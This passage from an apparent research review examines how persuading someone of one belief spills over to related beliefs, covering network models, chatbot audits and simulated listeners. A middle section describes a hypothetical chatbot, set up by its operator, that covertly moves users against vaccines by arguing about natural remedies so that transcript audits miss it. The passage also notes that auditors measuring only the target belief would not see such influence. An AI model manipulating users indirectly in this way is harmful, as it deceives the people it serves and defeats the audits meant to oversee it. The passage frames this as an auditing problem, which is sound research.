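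An Ising network that has had time to settle doesn't quite behave this way, because lowering a claim's τ by a given amount always divides its odds by the same number, whatever its links. Strong links can still make a belief look resistant by pushing it close to certainty. For example, dividing the odds by 4 lowers a belief at 50% by 30 points, to 20%, but lowers one at 95% by only 12 points, to 83%. This may partly explain why researchers have struggled to show that central attitudes are harder to change.

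Resistance like Alice's appears when the network gets stuck. In *The Theoretical and Statistical Ising Model*, Finnemann, Borsboom and colleagues (2021) simulated 40 strongly linked beliefs and gradually varied an outside influence on all of them. The beliefs stayed mostly on one side until the influence reached about 1.5 in the other direction, and then most of them switched together. Switching them back took an influence of about 1.5 in the original direction. If people's beliefs worked like this, most conversations would cause no spillover and a few would cause a great deal, which would probably last. Researchers might be able to detect this pattern from the spread of individual changes, but not from the average effect.

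The networks of beliefs theory adds other people to the picture. In Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024), in *Networks of beliefs*, each person has beliefs of their own and also beliefs about what their friends believe, which may be wrong. Three kinds of inconsistency can cause discomfort: between a person's own beliefs, between those beliefs and what they think their friends believe, and between what they think their friends believe and what the friends really believe. For the person's own beliefs, the discomfort D is

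D = β₁H₁ + β₂H₂

H₁ is the inconsistency among the person's own beliefs, and H₂ is the inconsistency between those beliefs and what the person thinks others believe. β₁ and β₂ are how much attention the person gives to each. H₁ equals −Σ τᵢbᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ, which is the Ising sum with its sign reversed, except that each belief b can take seven values from −1 to 1 instead of two. A change that lowers D is more likely than one that raises it.

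Suppose the link between Kennedy and Roswell is 0.4, as in many of the theory's simulations, and a person fully believes both. The pair contributes −0.4 to H₁. If a chatbot then lowers the Kennedy belief to −0.33, the pair contributes +0.13. The person feels pressure to lower the Roswell belief if they attend to this inconsistency, but not otherwise.

Attention affects spillover in two ways. In a two-belief Ising network with both leanings at zero, the ratio is tanh(βw), where tanh(y) = (exp(y) − exp(−y)) ÷ (exp(y) + exp(−y)). With a link (w) of 0.545, doubling attention (β) from 1 to 2 raises the ratio from 0.50 to 0.80. But the theory also predicts that attention to one's own consistency makes beliefs more extreme and harder to change. A chatbot that encouraged people to think about how their beliefs fit together might therefore change the target belief less but spread more of that change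 to related beliefs.

A survey of 973 Americans provides some evidence for the second effect. People who cared more about having consistent beliefs changed their beliefs less after reading about the safety of genetically modified food. The survey didn't randomise how much people cared, so something else about them may explain their resistance. The result also concerns resistance to a message rather than spillover.

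Dalege and colleagues also use simulations to explain why groups reach consensus, split into camps or become more extreme after discussion, and when a minority can win over a majority. They mention that minorities sometimes change others' related beliefs without changing the main one, but they simulate only direct influence. They acknowledge that people may knowingly tolerate inconsistency, and that links in the model can't change individually.

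### How many numbers each model needs

The more a model can represent, the more researchers have to estimate. These are the numbers needed to give probabilities for 15 conspiracy theories, each either true or false:

| Model | Numbers needed | How a change in one belief affects the others |
|---|---|---|
| Target belief alone | 1 | No prediction |
| Independent beliefs | 15 | No effect |
| One shared cause, as in the T example | 31 | All change, usually in the same direction |
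| Bayesian network with at most two parents per belief | up to 55 | Depends on the arrows |
| Pairwise Ising network | 120 | Depends on the links |
| No restrictions | 32,767 | Any pattern |

Without restrictions, a model of 15 theories has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations and needs 32,767 probabilities, because the last follows from the rest adding up to 1. The Ising network needs 120 numbers, 15 for leanings and 105 for links. The shared-cause model needs 31 probabilities, one for the cause and two for each theory. The Bayesian network seems to need few numbers, but researchers also have to decide where its arrows go.

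A large survey can provide rough estimates of 120 numbers for a population. Brandt's estimates of individual links replicated fairly well, with an average of about 1,700 people per country. But one person's ratings of 15 theories can't determine 120 numbers. Researchers would also have to ask about the links, which would take 105 more questions at one per pair. Using the population's links for everyone avoids the extra questions, but those links are wrong for many individuals.

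A sensible compromise might be a general outlook plus a few direct links where there is a clear reason, such as between Roswell and Area 51 or between rival accounts of the same death. Five such links would bring the total to 36. Researchers could then check whether the links improve predictions of which beliefs change after a conversation. If they don't, one outlook is enough for predicting those changes, even if people's beliefs are more complicated.

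### What a record of the target belief misses

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot manipulated someone, but has only measurements of that person's belief in the target claim before and after the conversation. The most obvious thing missing from this record is the full size of the influence. In the example with the shared cause, the record shows a fall of 28 points for Kennedy. If the person held ten other beliefs that depended on T in the same way as Roswell, each would have fallen by 14 points, for a total unrecorded change of 140 points, five times the recorded one.

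A chatbot could also change a belief without discussing it. Suppose its operator wants people to refuse a vaccine. The chatbot never mentions vaccines but argues, over several conversations, that natural remedies are safer than manufactured ones. An auditor who searched the transcripts for claims about vaccines would find none, and one who measured only beliefs about natural remedies would see a change in a fairly harmless opinion. To detect the influence, an auditor would have to measure beliefs about vaccines too, and compare these users with others whose chatbot hadn't been instructed to do this.

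This indirect route is usually inefficient. With a spillover ratio of 0.25, the operator has to change the neighbouring belief by 40 points to change the vaccine belief by 10. The indirect route makes sense only if the neighbouring belief is more than four times as easy to change, or if the operator mainly wants to avoid detection. The first condition could hold, because people may defend an opinion about vaccines much harder than one about herbal tea. The message about the dangers of measles improved attitudes to vaccines when a direct correction didn't, which also suggests that a neighbouring belief is sometimes the better target.

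A chatbot might change a link between two beliefs without changing either belief. For example, it could persuade someone that a politician's position on vaccines shows whether that politician is honest. The person's opinions of vaccines and of the politician might not change that day, but the next news story about vaccines would affect both. This change wouldn't show up in any of the models here from belief ratings alone, because their links are fixed, so an auditor would have to ask about the link itself.

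The Bayesian benchmark is of limited use in judging whether the influence was legitimate. If an untargeted belief changes by much more than the person's own conditional beliefs imply, something other than inference from the target, such as flattery, fear or a wish to agree, may have changed it. But general advice to think critically could have the same effect, and most people would not call that manipulation. A more worrying error is that someone who believes a well-constructed lie can revise all their other beliefs exactly as their conditional beliefs imply, and so pass the test. An auditor therefore has to check what the chatbot told people as well as how their beliefs changed.

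Measuring more beliefs also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 14 untargeted beliefs separately at the 5% level, and chance affects each independently, there is about a 51% probability that at least one will seem to have changed when none has. Individual ratings also vary by chance. If the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, two ratings of an unchanged belief will often differ by 14 points and occasionally by 28. In one person's answers, the 14-point fall in belief in Roswell would be indistinguishable from random error. Comparing several hundred randomly assigned users would reveal that the chatbot changes a neighbouring belief on average, but not which users it had affected.

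## Simulated listeners with linked beliefs

Measuring spillover in people can take hundreds of participants for a single chatbot and topic, so some researchers simulate the listener instead. They can then repeat the same conversation a thousand times from the same starting point, try arguments that would be unethical to try on people, and check the simulated listener's beliefs after every message without the questions affecting what it says next.

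Developers can use simulated listeners to compare or train persuasive chatbots. If a listener has only one belief, developers can't distinguish a chatbot that also changes several related beliefs from one that changes none of them. Giving the listener linked beliefs could let them see the difference, but only if the links resemble those in people.

### How a network listener works

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built simulated listeners for 27 debate propositions, such as "Social media are making people stupid". Each listener's beliefs form a small Bayesian network. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote four beliefs that might explain why people accept or reject each proposition, and drew the arrows between beliefs in the network. For social media, the four included the beliefs that algorithmic feeds shorten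 attention spans and that teaching digital literacy reduces the harm.

Four beliefs and a proposition can be true or false in 32 combinations. A second language model estimated how likely a random American adult would be to give each combination, and these estimates set the strength of the links. The researchers then removed unreliable links and any belief that no longer led to the proposition. This left an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs per network.

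When the persuader sends a message, the listener responds in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five claims. It judges which beliefs each claim bears on, which side it helps, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. The claims raise or lower the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

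In the second step, each claim acts as a piece of evidence. If it helps the persuader's side, its likelihood ratio is

likelihood ratio = 1 + (φ × r ÷ 3) × 2(p − 0.5)

where r is the claim's relevance to a belief, from 0 to 1, and p is how clearly it helps the persuader, from 0.5 (neutral) to 1. φ is the claim's force, which is greater when its style suits the listener. Some listeners respond to logic, some to emotion and some to authority.

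Suppose the persuader claims that feeds shorten attention spans, with φ = 1, r = 0.9 and p = 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24, which raises the listener's belief in this claim from 50% to about 55%. If the listener thinks the proposition is 70% likely when the claim is true and 30% likely when it is false, belief in the proposition rises from 50% to about 52%.

Spillover is therefore built into this listener, as it was into Brandt and Sleegers's simulations. Researchers can learn about people from this spillover only by comparing the simulated changes with real ones.

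### Comparing the listener with people

Moore and colleagues compared the network listener with two simpler ones. The first was a language model that played the listener and reported its belief in the proposition. The second also received the list of related beliefs and reported a number for each, with no rule for updating them. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the persuader in the human dialogues.

| Listener | Human-likeness score (0 to 100) | Prediction error (0 to 1) |
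|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 81.3 | 0.1429 |
| Language model with related beliefs | 64.2 | 0.1450 |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 0.1454 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 |

GPT-5.4 scored the human-likeness of 50 dialogues for each kind of listener. The paper lists only 32 human dialogues in the sampled condition, so GPT-5.4 may have scored some of them more than once. The network's score did not differ significantly from that of real people, and both were well above the language models' scores.

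The judge saw the messages and the listener's belief in the proposition after each one, but not the related beliefs, so its scores don't test spillover. A listener whose related beliefs changed in absurd ways could still have scored well if its replies were natural and its belief in the proposition changed at a believable pace.

The score may not show that the links helped. The language model that received the related beliefs scored no better than the one that didn't. The network listener also had a rule that changes beliefs in small steps, and the judge may have found small steps more human. To check this, researchers could give a listener the same rule but only one belief. If it also scored about 81, the links wouldn't be needed to reach that score.

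### Predicting changes in related beliefs

The prediction errors come from a separate group of 84 people and are closer to a test of spillover. These people discussed the social media proposition with GPT-5 and rated the four related beliefs before and after. Moore and colleagues started each simulated listener from a real person's beliefs, ran the conversation three times, and compared the results with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. For 76 of the 84, at least one other person had started with beliefs close enough to compare the two people as well.

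The paper and its appendix report how well each listener predicted the related beliefs, but not how far those beliefs moved in people. They report that the main belief moved towards the persuader's side by an average of 4 points out of 100 among 44 people and 44 points among the other 40, or about 23 points overall. At the ratio of 0.28 from the 2024 conspiracy experiment, each related belief would have moved by about 6 points. Anyone could calculate the actual figure from the public data.

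Even that figure would not give a proper spillover ratio. No control group rated the related beliefs, and because those beliefs are reasons for or against the proposition, the chatbot may have argued about some of them directly. For example, a chatbot arguing that social media make people stupid will probably bring up attention spans. A change in a belief the chatbot argued about is not spillover, so researchers would have to check the transcripts and keep only the beliefs it did not discuss.

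The network's error is only 0.0025 smaller than the plain language model's, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, when both miss by more than 14 points. Each figure averages the errors in the final main belief, the final related beliefs, and the change in the related beliefs. Only the last directly measures whether related beliefs changed by the right amount. If people's related beliefs hardly moved, a listener could do well on the final related beliefs by leaving them where they started. Moore and colleagues don't report how well such a listener would have done.

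All three simulations predicted people better than other people did, probably because guesses near the middle tend to have smaller errors on this measure. Suppose two people both start at 50, and one finishes at 40 and the other at 80. Using either person to predict the other gives an error of 40 points, while guessing 60 for both gives an error of 20. A simulation can therefore have a lower error than real people because its results vary less.

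The comparison also covers only one proposition, and each group of people with similar starting beliefs had about five members. Moore and colleagues call the result a "pilot signal", which seems right. It slightly favors the network but isn't a good reason to trust the network's predictions of spillover.

### How the choice of listener changes the results

The stronger argument for the network listener is that the language models sometimes behaved implausibly. Moore and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. In one dialogue about internet censorship, the plain language model moved less than half a point when GPT-5 argued with it, but 89 points with the bad persuader. On average, both language models moved more for the bad persuader than for GPT-5, while the network listener moved less for the bad persuader.

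The researchers then ranked the bad persuader against five leading language models. It came second of six when the simulated listener was the plain language model, first when the listener was the language model that knew the related beliefs, and last when the listener was the network. A developer who trained a chatbot against either language-model listener might end up with a chatbot that repeats itself.

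The network's sensible response here comes partly from its design. Under its instructions, bare assertions don't count as logic, and a claim with no logic, emotion or authority behind it has almost no effect. No people talked to the bad persuader, so the test shows only that one simulated listener is more plausible than the others.

Another test compared how far arguments for a proposition and arguments against it shifted the simulated listeners' beliefs, from mirrored starting points. The two shifts differed by an average of 8 points for the network, 15 for the plain language model and 24 for the other language model. Moore and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better, but people may also show a gap, because some propositions may be easier to defend than to attack.

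### Spillover from one language model to another

A language model can also show something like spillover without an explicit network of beliefs. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, when one of the agents' beliefs was amplified, a related belief moved with it, while an unimportant belief stayed comparatively stable. The outcomes mostly measured strength of commitment, such as how important the belief was and how much time it deserved, rather than whether it was true.

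Each agent had named the related belief itself. Some of these beliefs nearly repeated the original, so a change in both hardly counts as spillover. For example, one pair was the belief that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being and the belief that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness.

The comparison belief was also trivial. The agent chose it from a list of opinions such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Few people would devote much time to that cause, whatever else they had come to believe. An important belief on an unrelated subject would have been a better comparison.

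### Simulated people based on real belief networks

Researchers have tried to make simulated people more realistic by starting from human data. An early attempt, *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024), used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 controversial statements. A factor analysis, which finds answers that vary together, sorted the statements into nine groups. One group included belief in the Roswell UFO, ghosts and astrology.

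Chuang and colleagues then asked language models to play each person and rate the statements. Given only demographic details, ChatGPT missed the person's real answers by an average of 1.70 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding the person's answer to one statement from the same group reduced the error to 1.34, while adding an answer from a different group reduced it only to 1.67. The improvement from a same-group answer was large for supernatural beliefs and small for partisan ones.

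This shows that the models knew something about static constraint, but nobody in the study changed their mind, so it didn't test dynamic constraint.

A later project suggests that predicting change is harder. In *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot interviewed people about health care, surveillance or zoning. During each interview, it built a network of the person's reasons and used it to choose follow-up questions. Language models then used the interviews to predict each person's current beliefs and how these would change under new conditions, such as surveillance footage being kept for only two days.

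GPT-4o predicted 75% of the current beliefs correctly and 63% of the updates, allowing a small margin of error on the updates. When 13 of the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 85% of the time on both tasks. Longer extracts from the interviews seemed to help with current beliefs but hardly affected predictions of updates. So a model may not be able to predict how someone will revise their beliefs, even with a fairly full record of them. The updates were people's own guesses about hypothetical situations, and real persuasion might be even harder to predict.

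*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that simulated people need traceable belief structures so that researchers can see why one changed position. It also warns against demanding perfect consistency, because real people contradict themselves. A network listener that revises every linked belief correctly may therefore be a poor model of a real voter.

### Beliefs that fit together too well

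Language models playing survey respondents tend to be more consistent in their opinions than real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three models with people in three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among the simulated respondents as among the real ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, had the most exaggerated correlations.

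This could greatly inflate simulated spillover. Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.10 in people, and all of it comes from one opinion influencing the other. The spillover ratio in standard deviations would then be about 0.10, and a correlation 4.6 times as strong would raise it to 0.46. The real bias could be larger or smaller, since a language model's answers, like people's, may be correlated even if changing one doesn't change the other.

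The network listener may have the same problem, because a language model also estimated the strength of its links. Moore and colleagues used a model trained to reproduce the range of answers people give, which may help, but they did not take the links from a human survey.

Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem either. Bang and colleagues found that the usual ways of making simulated people more varied weakened the correlations mainly by making each person's answers less stable. When real people answered the same question twice over ten days, their answers crossed the midpoint of the scale 8% of the time. Answers from simulated people based on the Qwen model did so 15% to 18% of the time, although nothing had happened to them in between. A researcher looking at one simulated person could easily mistake such a change for spillover.

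When the researchers gave each simulated person lasting views that departed from their party's line on particular issues, the correlations came closer to human ones. The errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

Simulated people also overreact to messages. In an experiment with real people, a news story about a subject such as crime or health care changed opinion on government spending in that area by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. In the simulations by Bang and colleagues, the effect was 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Google's Gemma. With the improved simulated people, it was still 0.39 and 0.31.

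That experiment could also have tested spillover, because everyone gave their views on five spending areas and each story concerned only one. But Bang and colleagues report only how well the simulations matched all 20 effects together, not how well they matched the 16 untargeted ones. The simulations could have matched fairly well overall just by getting the four targeted effects roughly right.

A simulated person may also link beliefs because they are worded similarly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares 14,000 European survey respondents with simulated versions of them. It argues that a model gives the typical answer for a person's profile, relying on the parts of the profile closest in meaning to the question. If models treat a newly changed belief the same way, spillover will reach beliefs that sound like the target, whether or not real people connect them, and the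 resulting pattern would look very much like a belief network.

### Realism depends on the model and the task

Some simulated listeners are more realistic than others, so they shouldn't all be dismissed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, but another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to the human pattern.

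The unrealistic simulator responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of correct positions and 49% of incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. A simulated conspiracy believer that behaved this way would accept accurate debunking too easily and resist false claims too well.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, had 12 models play 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to revise their own. On average, the models changed their ratings more than the people did. In 11 of the 12 models, the changes followed other people's ratings more closely than they did in humans. How much a model changed its ratings also had little relation to how much the person it played had changed theirs. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, some of them very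 small, so newer ones may do better.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that a persuader got similar average scores when it debated people and when it debated simulations built from their profiles. However, the study tested only one persuader, and a language model assigned the scores. The result doesn't show that several persuaders would rank in the same order with simulations as with people, let alone that the simulations' related beliefs would change as people's do.

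### What simulated listeners are good for

Spillover in simulated listeners is therefore not an estimate of spillover in people. But unlike with people, researchers know what a simulated listener believes and how those beliefs are linked, so they could use simulations to test their methods before running an expensive experiment. For example, they could simulate one population with linked beliefs and another with independent beliefs, then check whether they can distinguish the two using the planned questionnaire and sample size. An auditor could also plant a hidden change in a related belief and check whether the audit detects it.

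Simulations can also help researchers choose what to measure. If a network predicts that an argument about attention spans will change beliefs about school phone bans but not about online privacy, researchers can test the prediction by measuring both beliefs in an experiment with people.
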